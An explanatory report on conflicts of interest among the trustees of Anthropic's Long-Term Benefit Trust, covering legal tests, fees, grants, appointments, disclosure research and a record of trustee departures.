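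These findings are correlations, and they concern business success more than public safety. Still, they are evidence against the fear that overseers with no stake will let a company be run badly. They also suggest that Anthropic's separate body of trustees is a better design than OpenAI's overlapping boards. But a government authority supervises Danish foundations, whereas Anthropic's Trust has no such supervisor.

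Such overseers may use their power to overhaul a company's board, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025. The foundation holds a little over a quarter of Novo Nordisk's shares but about 77% of the votes. The company had been losing ground in weight-loss drugs to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. In October 2025 the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave because they could not agree with the foundation on the future of the board. The directors had wanted to add some new skills and keep some continuity. The foundation wanted a much bigger change and thought the board had been too slow to respond to the American market. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, took over as the company's chair that November.

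Nobody could call these overseers passive. But they stepped in over commercial performance, and they had good reason to care about it, because the foundation pays for its scientific and humanitarian grants largely out of what the company earns. Supporting the company's business is also one of the foundation's stated purposes. A board member who would never personally receive a krone of the dividends could still want them to grow. (Individual board members may own Novo Nordisk shares privately as well, so the case isn't a pure test.)

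OpenAI's nonprofit is in a similar position, but Anthropic's Trust is different because it has no grants to fund. Its trustees could still put commercial success first if they thought it served the Trust's purpose, but not because the Trust needed the money.

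## What counts as a conflict when a trustee owns no shares?

Owning no shares rules out only the conflicts that come from share ownership. The most detailed legal tests for other kinds of conflict apply to company directors. Trust law governs trustees, and its default rules are stricter, but the people who write a trust's terms can relax them.

### Delaware's tests for directors

Delaware's courts have traditionally asked whether a director is disinterested in a deal and, separately, whether the director is independent of anyone who has an interest in it. Suppose a company wants to buy a warehouse. A director who owns the warehouse is not disinterested, because she would gain something that the shareholders would not. A director who works for the warehouse's owner may gain nothing from the sale, but he is not independent, because he might vote to please his boss. A gain that all shareholders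 get in proportion to their holdings doesn't make a director interested.

Directors can lack independence even when they have no money at stake. In a 2003 case, two directors of the software company Oracle had investigated claims that some of their colleagues traded on inside information. Both investigators were Stanford professors with nothing to gain from the trades. But one of the accused was also a Stanford professor, and another chaired a foundation that had given Stanford millions. Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, was a major donor who had discussed giving more. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that Oracle had not shown the investigators to be independent.

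Oracle lost partly because a special committee of this kind has to prove its own independence. Usually a shareholder has to prove that directors are not independent, which is hard to do with evidence of friendship alone. In 2004 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that moving in the same social circles as Martha Stewart was not enough to cast doubt on the independence of her company's directors.

Delaware rewrote section 144 of its corporation law in March 2025. It lets a company protect a deal in which a director has an interest, for example by getting the informed approval of directors who have no interest in it. The new version combines the courts' two questions in one definition. A "disinterested director" is not a party to the deal and has neither a material interest in it nor a material relationship with anyone who has such an interest. An interest or relationship is material if it would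 reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity.

The 2025 changes also make it harder to challenge the directors of listed companies. If the board has decided that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, courts presume the director is disinterested in any deal he or she is not a party to. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome this presumption. It is not enough by itself that the director owes his or her seat to someone with an interest in the deal.

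Section 144 covers directors, officers and controlling shareholders. Anthropic's Trust probably counts as a controlling shareholder, because the 2025 definition includes anyone with the right to elect a majority of the board. This would matter if Anthropic did a deal with the Trust itself. It is much less clear that the section would cover, say, a donation from Anthropic to a charity run by one trustee.

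### The stock exchange's test

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, has a more mechanical test. A company's board has to decide that a director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment, and some relationships rule the director out automatically. These include:

- working for the company at any time in the past three years
- receiving more than $120,000 from it in any 12 months of the past three years, apart from fees for serving on the board
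- being an executive officer of an organisation that exchanges large payments with the company, meaning more than 5% of the recipient's yearly revenue or $200,000, whichever is greater

Nasdaq does not treat owning shares as a bar to independence. Anthropic forbids its trustees from owning shares in the company, but that rule doesn't by itself limit business between the company and a trustee's employer.

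The Nasdaq test applies only to directors, but it is a useful standard for trustees. A trustee who runs a charity with revenue of $100 million would fail it if the company gave the charity more than $5 million in a year.

### The trustee's duty of loyalty

The strict version of a trustee's duty goes back to an English case of 1726, *Keech v Sandford*. A trustee held the lease of a market on behalf of a child. When the landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, the trustee took it for himself. The judge made him give up the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have had the lease and nobody proved fraud.

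Courts that apply the strict rule don't ask whether a trustee's deal was fair. They reason that a trustee who can profit from the role will be tempted to, and that a beneficiary will rarely be able to prove that the trustee did. The legal scholar John Langbein argued in 2005 that trustees should be able to defend a conflicted deal by showing that it was in the beneficiaries' best interest. Even under the strict rule, a conflict is allowed if a court or the beneficiaries approve it, or if the document that sets up the trust permits it.

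Delaware gives people who draft a trust's terms unusual freedom to restrict or even remove a trustee's duties, although they cannot excuse wilful misconduct. Morley and colleagues describe Anthropic's Trust as a common law trust under Delaware law, so how strict its trustees' duty is depends heavily on its terms. Those terms were still undisclosed on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article. Two weeks earlier, loops had noted that the Trust did not have to file anything publicly.

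| Test | What it asks | Binds directors? | Binds trustees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware section 144 | Does this person have a material interest in the deal, or a material relationship with someone who does? | Yes | Not as individuals, though it may cover the Trust as a controlling shareholder |
| Nasdaq independence | Has this person recently worked for the company, been on its payroll or run an organisation with large payments to or from it? | Yes | No |
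| Strict trust loyalty | Could the trustee gain from the role in a way the trust's terms don't allow? | No | Yes, unless the terms relax it |
| Relaxed trust loyalty | Was the decision in the trust's best interest despite the conflict? | No | Only where the terms or a court allow it |

Even the strict rule does not fit Anthropic's trustees well. It deals best with trustees who take trust property or profit from their position, and the Trust's main property is its Class T stock. A trustee who sold a vote for a board seat would clearly break the rule, but one whose employer buys Claude at the normal price probably would not, even if the relationship somewhat affected the trustee's judgment.

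### Fees and work for the company

A trustee's fee is a financial tie to the company. A flat fee doesn't rise with the share price, so it gives no direct reason to favour a profitable release, but a trustee who needs the money has a reason to try to keep the seat.

The risk that a fee will influence a trustee depends on who decides whether the trustee stays. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit. The existing trustees make appointments by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. A trustee who wants to keep the fee therefore has more reason to please the other trustees than the company's executives.

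Unpaid help can also create a tie to the company. When Ben Bernanke joined the Trust, Anthropic announced that he would also contribute to its economic research. If the trustees later had to judge whether Anthropic was being honest about AI's effect on jobs, Bernanke might be judging work he had helped to shape. This is a possible conflict, and there is no evidence that it has affected any decision.

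### Who pays for a trustee's day job?

Several trustees have led nonprofits that depend on grants. A nonprofit's chief executive usually has to raise money, so a donor with a large stake in Anthropic might influence such a trustee more than the trustee's fee does. The Oracle case suggests that courts can take this kind of tie seriously even when the donor gives the person nothing directly.

The best documented link runs through Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its grant records include:

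- about $5 million in 2022 for AI governance work at the Center for a New American Security, the think tank led by the trustee Richard Fontaine
- up to $64.7 million in 2022 for safe water work at Evidence Action, the charity led by the former trustee Kanika Bahl
- repeated large grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, led by the former trustee Zach Robinson

The first two grants came before Fontaine and Bahl joined the Trust, so they can't have been rewards for anything the two did as trustees. But an organisation that has received one large grant may hope for another.

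Moskovitz has reportedly moved a stake in Anthropic worth about $500 million into a nonprofit, so he would not personally profit from it. Organisations that receive his grants still have a tie to Anthropic, because a higher share price could leave more money for grants.

Any claim that a trustee has gone easy on Anthropic to please Coefficient Giving would be speculation. The donor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on reducing risks from AI, and it may instead prefer a trustee who is tough on the company.

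Corporate donors are another possible source of pressure. The Center for a New American Security publishes lists of its supporters, which have included Google and Microsoft. Both own Anthropic shares, and Zinner puts Google's stake after the public offering at 13.4%. Nasdaq's 5% limit would not apply to a donation from either, because it covers only payments between an organisation and the company itself.

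### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic may soon be a major donor itself. In *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026, the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic listed large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people as possible uses of the money.

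At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% of the shares is worth $75 billion. If the baseline were also $1.5 trillion, a 50% rise would take the company to $2.25 trillion and allow the Fund a 7% stake, worth $157.5 billion. The Fund's value would more than double while the company's value rose by half.

Who decides where the Fund's money goes matters a great deal for trustees who run charities. On 21 October EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet disclosed who would oversee the Fund. Kahn described it as separate from the Trust. But the Fund is a limited liability company (LLC) wholly owned by Anthropic, and under Delaware law an LLC's owner controls it unless the LLC agreement says otherwise. By default, then, Anthropic's management and board have the final say.

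The Trust is indirectly connected to the Fund, because it elects most of the directors who may decide to give the Fund more shares. If trustees also chose the grants, they would have the incentive Fried and Reiter describe at OpenAI's nonprofit, where higher profits leave more to spend on causes the overseers care about. Keeping trustees out of grant decisions avoids that problem, but a trustee who runs a charity could still hope for a grant from a company whose board the trustee helps choose.

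The Clinton Health Access Initiative, the global health charity that Neil Buddy Shah leads, would be an obvious candidate for a grant from a fund of this kind. No source reports that it has received or asked for one. The simplest protection would be to bar the Fund from giving to any organisation that a trustee leads, during the trustee's term and for some time afterwards. It could seem harsh to deny a good health charity money because of its chief executive's other role, but the charity could choose a different chief executive, or the Trust a different trustee.

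Private giving by Anthropic's shareholders would be harder to control. EconoTimes reported the company's estimate that the Fund and earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public benefit. That would be about $300 billion at the November valuation. Any nonprofit leader who works on AI or global health might reasonably hope for some of that money, even one who owns no shares.

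### An employer that buys the product

Christopher Stubbs, the Harvard astrophysicist who joined the Trust in October 2026, is a good test case for what counts as a conflict. Until that month he was the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. There he helped its members get access to leading AI models, including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

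Harvard announced on 1 October that Stubbs was stepping down as adviser, and Anthropic announced his appointment to the Trust less than three weeks later. No source reports that he left to avoid a conflict, though the timing might suggest it. The Harvard Crimson gives no reason for his departure, and Stubbs referred its questions to Anthropic.

One worry is that an adviser might favour a supplier that could later offer him a prestigious post. This would be a conflict in his job at Harvard, but only if he had the post in mind when he helped to arrange access. There is no evidence that he did, and he also helped to obtain models from other companies.

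A trustee might also go easy on Anthropic because his employer relies on Claude. If the trustees thought Anthropic should withdraw a dangerous model, Stubbs's colleagues might lose a tool they use every day. But they could switch to a rival's model, and Stubbs has tenure, so this pressure seems fairly weak. Even if he were a director, Nasdaq's rule on payments would not disqualify him as independent, because a professor is not an executive officer of the university.

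Stubbs's continuing work at Harvard may matter more than his old job. The Harvard Crimson reports that he will stay on the faculty's committee on generative AI. Harvard has also set aside $50 million for university-wide research priorities and computing, including wider access to commercial AI models. If the committee compares Claude with a rival product, Stubbs should leave the room. That would protect Harvard, and the committee would lose little of his help because he could still advise on questions such as how students should use AI in essays.

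Stubbs's successor as adviser, Douglas Finkbeiner, spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. This is a documented tie between Harvard and the company, but it is not evidence about Stubbs's own conduct. It shows how hard it may be to find people who understand AI and have had no dealings with the companies that make it.

### Policy work and rival companies

A trustee who also advises governments on AI could have a conflict in either role. They might support rules that suit the company when advising a government, or avoid criticising the company as a trustee if the criticism would embarrass a government they work with.

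Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led California's working group on the most advanced AI models before he joined the Trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The group had finished its work with a final report in June 2025. Fontaine's overlap is continuing, because his think tank publishes research on AI and national security while Anthropic lobbies on some of the same questions. Kahn reports that Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology.

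None of this is improper in itself, and Anthropic presented Fontaine's national security experience as a reason for choosing him. A ban on policy work would exclude many of the people best able to judge whether an AI model threatens national security. A better rule would require trustees to tell any government they advise that they are trustees, and not to advise on a contract or rule that would affect Anthropic much more than its competitors.

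A financial interest in a rival could make a trustee too strict instead of too lenient. A trustee with $5 million of OpenAI stock might profit if Anthropic delayed a good model for no reason. A rule against owning Anthropic shares would not prevent this conflict.

Some companies both compete with Anthropic and own shares in it. Google's 13.4% of Anthropic was worth about $200 billion at the November valuation. If Google's parent company, Alphabet, were worth $4 trillion, about 5% of its value would come from Anthropic, and a trustee with $1 million of Alphabet shares would indirectly hold about $50,000 of Anthropic. But the trustee would own far more of Google's competing AI business. It is hard to predict whether these holdings would bias the trustee for or against Anthropic, so a sensible rule would cover shares in all the main AI developers.

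Funds that track the whole stock market are a much smaller problem. US government ethics rules generally let officials keep diversified funds, because a decision about one company hardly changes the value of such a fund. Trustees could reasonably have the same exemption.

People sometimes infer a conflict of interest just because someone has left. Jay Kreps, a technology executive whom the Trust had put on Anthropic's board, stepped down in May 2026. loops wrote that this was "presumably due to a conflict of interest", but offered no evidence.

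### Friends, shared causes and future jobs

Paul Christiano, one of the Trust's first five trustees, had once shared a house with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the company he was overseeing. Both men worked at OpenAI in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave it money. The funder disclosed that its own head, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same house as both of them and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president.

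Many of these people also had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time and has treated AI risk as a priority for years. Sharing that concern is not a conflict of interest, and it could be a qualification for a job that involves judging safety. Friendship is more of a problem, because a trustee may find it painful to remove a director whom a friend wants to keep, or to accept that the friend has behaved badly.

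Later appointees have been less connected to the company, but executives still play some part in recruiting them. In the announcement of his appointment, Fontaine said that conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the trustees had convinced him that Anthropic took the challenges of AI seriously. It would be odd to join such a body without meeting the company's leaders, but their involvement makes people they find very difficult to deal with less likely to take the job.

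A trustee's hope of a job at the company may be the hardest conflict to manage. The prospect is realistic, since Cuéllar moved from the Trust to the company. A trustee can want a job without mentioning it, so there may be nothing to disclose. Nor can the trustee remove the conflict by selling something, as they could with shares.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Many organisations deal with these ties by making people declare them. The economist George Loewenstein, with Daylian Cain and Don Moore, tested this remedy in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to guess the value of coins in jars. Each guesser saw the jar briefly from a distance and got advice from another student who had examined it more closely.

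The researchers paid all the guessers for accuracy but varied how they paid the advisers. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Only some of the guessers whose advisers wanted a high guess learned about this conflict. The table gives rounded averages.

| Adviser's incentive | Advice | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
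| High guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate by about $4 more. Guessers became more suspicious but allowed for only about $3 of extra exaggeration, so their guesses were higher than they would have been without disclosure. Advisers did better as a result, and guessers did worse.

Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons: advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel that a warning makes biased advice fair. The experiment used students and small sums, and the advisers didn't know the people they were misleading, so the exact figures are a poor guide to what happens in a boardroom.

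In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers found more evidence of both explanations. They also found that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. Anthropic's trustees know that the company's executives own shares, so they could get a second opinion on an important safety question from an expert who owns none.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict, but often felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Similarly, when a trustee has just declared a friendship with a director, the other trustees could feel uncomfortable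 voting against that director, and a secret ballot might help.

Disclosure had better effects in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), where advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. Public disclosure could likewise discourage trustees from taking on new ties, even if it does little about the ties they can't avoid.

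Disclosure sometimes seems to have no effect. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues gave some reviewers at a medical journal full details of the authors' conflicts of interest. Those reviewers gave the papers almost the same ratings as reviewers who did not get the details. The reviewers were experts, so knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee that someone can adjust for another person's bias.

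### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure is only one way to manage a conflict, and the others fail in different ways.

| Remedy | What it can prevent | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: ban the tie for anyone in the role | Self-dealing and honest bias from that tie | Excludes some good candidates |
| Divestment: sell the interest before starting | Any further gain from the interest | May bring a large tax bill, and old loyalties can remain |
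| Disclosure: declare the tie | Secret ties, and some new ones | Leaves the bias in place and can make advice worse |
| Recusal: stay out of the affected decision | A conflicted vote on that decision | Leaves fewer people to decide, and fails if the tie affects everything |
| Resignation: leave the role | Any further decisions under the conflict | Loses the person's experience and doesn't undo earlier decisions |
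| Cooling-off period: wait before taking a job with the company | A quick move to the company, and some of the temptation to seek one | May put off candidates, and does nothing about other ties |

Barring trustees from owning shares works well because plenty of capable people own no Anthropic stock or could sell it. If the ban also covered every kind of grant or friendship, there might be almost nobody eligible who knew enough about AI to do the job.

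Selling shares can bring a large tax bill. Suppose an early investor bought Anthropic shares for $1 million that are now worth $50 million. At the top US federal rate of 23.8% on long-term gains, the investor would owe about $11.7 million after selling. Many federal officials can postpone this tax if they sell to avoid a conflict, but private trustees get no such relief. Someone who keeps the shares should not become a trustee.

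Recusal suits a narrow conflict, such as a contract with a trustee's university. With four trustees in office, though, a second recusal would leave only two people to decide, and they may disagree. Recusal also helps little with the Trust's main power, choosing directors, because that choice affects nearly everything the company does. A trustee whose charity depends on Anthropic's shareholders would have to stay out of every election, so resignation is better in that case.

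Of these remedies, only a cooling-off period directly addresses a trustee's hope of a job at the company. American audit law has a similar rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. Anthropic could promise not to hire former trustees for a year or two after they leave the Trust. This would barely restrict the company's hiring, because it can recruit almost anyone else. It could deter candidates who want to keep the option open, but the Trust may not need them.

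## How does Anthropic keep its trustees free of a financial stake?

Anthropic keeps its trustees free of a financial stake mainly by barring them from owning its shares. The Trust's own stock carries no claim on the company's money, so neither the trustees nor the Trust gains financially when the share price rises. These safeguards look solid, but the company has a say in choosing the trustees and probably pays them, which weakens the protection. The protection doesn't extend to the directors the trustees elect, who may own shares.

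### Why the Trust itself gains nothing

Barring trustees from owning shares would not keep them financially disinterested if the Trust itself had a valuable stake. If a foundation owned 25% of Anthropic and the company's value rose 10%, from $1.5 trillion to $1.65 trillion, the foundation would gain $37.5 billion. Its board members could not keep the money, but they would have more to give away, and a cautious decision that lowered the share price would reduce their grants. Anthropic's Trust has no such stake, so it would gain nothing from the same rise.

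loops reports that an amendment to the charter in September 2026 turned the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into a single share. This made no difference to its votes, because it is the only holder. Under that charter, the share could become ordinary stock only if the trustees and a large majority of several classes of shareholders agreed. If it converted one for one, the Trust would own one ordinary share, which Zinner reports was worth $88.91 at the close of trading on 20 November.

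The Class T stock pays no dividends, and Kahn describes it as having "no economic value", but somebody who wanted to control the board of a $1.5 trillion company might pay billions for it. The trustees' legal duty and the charter's restrictions on transfer have to prevent such a sale.

The public offering has also made the ban on equity slightly harder to keep. While Anthropic was private, a trustee was unlikely to acquire its shares by accident. Now a pension fund may buy them on the trustee's behalf. If a trustee had $1 million in a fund that held 2% of its assets in Anthropic, the trustee would indirectly own $20,000 of the company, and a 10% rise in the share price would add $2,000 to the value of that stake. A written ban on equity would need to exempt diversified funds, or it would forbid even small indirect holdings like this one.

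### Who pays for the trustees and their work?

The Trust has no dividends to spend on lawyers and scientists, as a foundation might. According to Morley and colleagues, its agreement with Anthropic instead lets trustees request any resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse if the expense is clearly unreasonable and manifestly exceeds the benefit to the Trust.

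If the trustees wanted $5 million for outside experts to test a new model, executives who were confident in the model might think the tests a waste of money, even though Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. The trustees would then have to argue with the people they oversee about whether to check the executives' work. A fixed yearly budget would avoid this. It should not be a percentage of revenue, because the Trust would then have more to spend whenever the company sold more.

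The trustees' fees, which do not depend on profits, raise a similar problem. Neither the company's 2023 announcement nor the account by Morley and colleagues states how much the fees are or who pays them. Anthropic very likely pays them, because the Trust has no income of its own.

Even if trustees get no share of the profits, someone may still be able to raise or cut their fee. If executives could change it every year, they could quietly reward agreeable trustees. The US Constitution guards against this danger for federal judges by forbidding Congress to cut their pay while they are in office. A similar promise to trustees would protect them less, because their terms last only a year. It would be safer to fix the fee for several years at a time and pay every ordinary trustee the same amount.

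### How trustees choose their successors

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, but only Neil Buddy Shah remains from that group. Serving trustees chose Richard Fontaine, Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs. The company's remaining influence on the Trust comes through consultation.

Accounts differ on what this consultation requires of the trustees. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic used the looser phrase "in consultation with Anthropic", as it had for Fontaine. Zinner's account of the final prospectus mentions only advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. A duty to give notice is weaker than a duty to consult because the trustees need not consider any reply. The notice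 requirement may have replaced the earlier duty to consult or been added to it. None of these accounts mentions a company veto.

Daniela Amodei chairs the board and belongs to the founders' company that holds the Class F share. She also sits on the nominating committee, so she learns about a candidate before the appointment is final, even though she is one of the people the trustees are supposed to help hold to account.

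Even without a veto, this could have a considerable effect over several appointments. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 4 in every 10 suitable candidates are willing to confront management when necessary, and that executives' doubts lead the trustees to drop half of those 4. The willing candidates are then 2 out of 8, or 25% instead of 40%. If the trustees filled all five seats at random from such a pool, the chance of a majority willing to confront management would fall from about 32% to about 10%. Each decision might look reasonable on its own, since executives can usually find a respectable objection to somebody they expect to be difficult.

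No source reports that Anthropic has talked the trustees out of a candidate. But such a conversation would probably stay private, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it has never happened.

The trustees still have fairly good reasons to consult the company about candidates. The company may know that a candidate is negotiating a contract with it, has invested in a rival or once leaked confidential information. Trustees also depend on executives for much of their information about the company, and a trustee whom nobody there will talk to might achieve little. Morley and colleagues present consultation as a form of accountability, which the Trust needs because a body that picks its own members can become a closed circle of friends. They compare the way trustees choose their successors to the way directors of nonprofit hospitals choose theirs.

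The Trust's power over the board also reduces the risk that management will steer appointments. Since February 2026 the Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors, so when trustees consult the board, they are partly consulting people they chose. But this also reduces outside input, because the trustees pick directors who then advise on new trustees.

Anthropic could keep most of the benefits and avoid most of the risk by limiting what it may object to. The trustees would draw up a shortlist on their own. The company would then raise any concerns in writing, limited to facts such as a conflict of interest, a security problem or a legal bar. The trustees could say publicly whether the company had objected to the person they appointed.

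### One-year terms

Short terms make trustees re-evaluate each other, and nobody has to give a reason for letting a term run out. Short terms therefore make it as easy to part with a trustee who asks too many questions as with one who never reads the papers.

How easily a difficult trustee could lose their seat depends on the voting rules. With four trustees in office, a majority is three. If renewal required three votes and trustees could not vote on their own renewal, a trustee would need the support of all three colleagues, so any one of them could block the renewal. If the trustee could vote, the support of two colleagues would be enough.

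By contrast, governors of the US Federal Reserve serve terms of up to 14 years, and nobody who has served a full term can have another. This gives them little reason to please whoever controls reappointment, but it can also leave a poor governor in place for a long time. For the Trust, a single term of about five years would be a sensible compromise. The trustees would also need a way to remove a trustee for neglect or misconduct, giving written reasons.

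### From undisclosed terms to a public agreement

A *Wall Street Journal* article by Theo Francis, which Bilanz published in German on 22 October 2026, called the Trust opaque. Anthropic's executives had been showing investors the company's rapidly growing revenue and fast-improving technology, but not the terms of the Trust, which could fill the board and block important decisions.

Others had complained about this before. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the worry that anyone who read the trust agreement would immediately see that the Trust had no real power. In early October 2026, loops called on Anthropic to publish that agreement and a separate voting agreement that the Trust seemed to be a party to. loops thought the voting agreement might commit the Trust to choosing directors in particular ways.

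Four days after the *Journal*'s account, Anthropic filed its registration statement with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they included the trust agreement, so the agreement is no longer secret. Rijo also lists a stockholders' agreement, but nothing called a voting agreement. There may be an innocent reason for the absence of a voting agreement, because private companies often end such agreements when they go public.

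Publishing the trust agreement matters for conflicts of interest because a trust's written terms can relax the strict duty of loyalty that would otherwise apply. The table compares what Anthropic, its lawyers and journalists have said about the trustees' position with the details a good trust agreement would specify.

| Subject | What they have said | What the agreement should settle |
|---|---|---|
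| Equity | Trustees hold none | Whether the ban covers spouses, family trusts and employers |
| Pay | For time and service, with no share of profits | The amount, the payer and who may change it |
| Term | One year, renewable without limit | Whether trustees vote on their own renewal |
| Removal | Nothing in the 2023 announcement or the lawyers' account | Who may remove a trustee during a term, and on what grounds |
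| Recusal, gifts and outside work | Nothing in the 2023 announcement or the lawyers' account | When a trustee must step aside, and what a trustee may accept |
| Later jobs | One trustee left for a job at Anthropic in August 2026 | How long a trustee must wait |

The first row matters in practice. Rijo reports that two charities own Anthropic shares and have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote them. A trustee who led a charity with a holding like that could personally own no shares and still run an organisation that grew richer with the company. A ban on personal shareholding wouldn't prevent this conflict. The simplest rule would treat shares held by a trustee's employer as the trustee's own.

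The last row matters because a ban on equity during a trustee's term does not stop the trustee from receiving shares afterwards. Suppose a trustee sees a 5% chance of later getting a job at Anthropic that comes with $10 million in stock. That prospect is worth $500,000 on average, ten times as much as a $50,000 fee. (These figures are invented.) The incentive differs somewhat from that of owning shares today. Companies usually set a new employee's grant in dollars, so a high share price beforehand may add little to it. The trustee therefore has more reason to stay on good terms with the people who do the hiring than to push up the share price.

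Whatever its terms, the trust agreement did not keep Cuéllar from moving to Anthropic in August. The company already has a rule about employees' next jobs. Rijo reports that they lose their Class E shares, a new type with limited votes and no economic rights, if they go to work for a competitor. A rule for trustees would need to cover moves from the Trust to Anthropic.

### "Intended to operate as"

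Anthropic has become more careful in how it describes the Trust. In 2023 it stated as fact that the Trust "is an independent body of five financially disinterested members". In its October 2026 filing, it wrote only that the Trust "is intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees".

The change is only weak evidence of doubt, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus and lawyers soften almost everything in one. They would be particularly wary of guaranteeing the independence of people who do not work for the company and who may form new ties after the filing. But if a trustee turned out to have a hidden interest in Anthropic, an investor would find it harder to prove that the newer sentence had been false than the older one.

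The filing also lists the same fields of expertise for the trustees as in 2023: AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. With Paul Christiano gone, the Trust had no well-known AI safety researcher in late October 2026, so the word "intended" may be as necessary for the trustees' expertise as for their independence.

### The directors may own shares

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports, citing the filing, that the trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. Any decision about a dangerous model would therefore fall to people who may have money at stake.

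This matters most on the board's safety and risk committee. KSL reports that its members in October included Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, two of the directors the Trust elected. The third member, Reed Hastings, was the lead independent director. KSL gives no figures for their shares or pay. US securities rules require a prospectus to show how many of the company's shares each director owns, so the holdings are at least public. The required table of directors' pay normally covers only the last full financial year, which would leave out Narasimhan, who joined the board in April 2026. Rijo lists a separate exhibit on directors' pay.

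The size of a director's shareholding affects how much influence the trustees have over that director. Suppose a director earns $400,000 a year from the board and is considering a risky release that would raise the share price by 2%. If the trustees would remove the director for voting for it recklessly, the vote could cost the director a year's pay.

| Director's shares | Gain from a 2% rise | Compared with a year's pay |
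|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $40,000 | One tenth |
| $20 million | $400,000 | Equal |
| $100 million | $2 million | Five times |

A director with $2 million of shares has more to lose from dismissal by the trustees than to gain from the release. For a director with $100 million, the threat of dismissal is almost irrelevant, because dismissed directors normally keep the shares they already own outright. The director's overall wealth also matters. Hastings is a billionaire, so even $20 million would be at most 2% of his fortune, and he probably cares more about his reputation or the decision itself.

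Anthropic reasoned in 2023 that directors who answer to both the Trust and shareholders would have a reason to balance the interests of the two. Letting these directors own shares can be useful, because a stake gives them a reason to stay informed and good candidates may expect stock. The trustees, who have no financial stake, can then judge whether the directors are being fair.

But the trustees see much less than the directors do. If Narasimhan and Liddell honestly underestimated a danger because they wanted a launch to succeed, the trustees might never learn that the danger was open to dispute. The studies of bargaining and auditing give some reason to expect this kind of bias.

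The Trust could reduce the problem by electing only people who agree to own no Anthropic shares and to take their pay in cash. That might leave fewer experienced business leaders to choose from, and the full board needs some of them. Applying the rule only to the safety and risk committee would be much easier, because the committee had only two members in October and Anthropic could afford to pay them generously in cash.

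## Why have trustees left, and which left because of a conflict?

Nine people had served on Anthropic's Trust by November 2026, and five of them had left. Anthropic attributed only one departure, Jason Matheny's, to potential conflicts of interest. Two others took jobs they couldn't combine with the role, and two finished their terms.

| Trustee | Outside post on joining | Joined | Left | Stated reason | Successor |
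|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 | To prevent possible conflicts with RAND's policy work | Fontaine |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 | New post at the US AI Safety Institute | Cuéllar |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term | Bernanke |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term | Stubbs |
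| Neil Buddy Shah | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving | | |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving | | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 | Job at Anthropic | None by 10 November 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution | July 2026 | Still serving | | |
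| Christopher Stubbs | Professor, Harvard University | October 2026 | Still serving | | |

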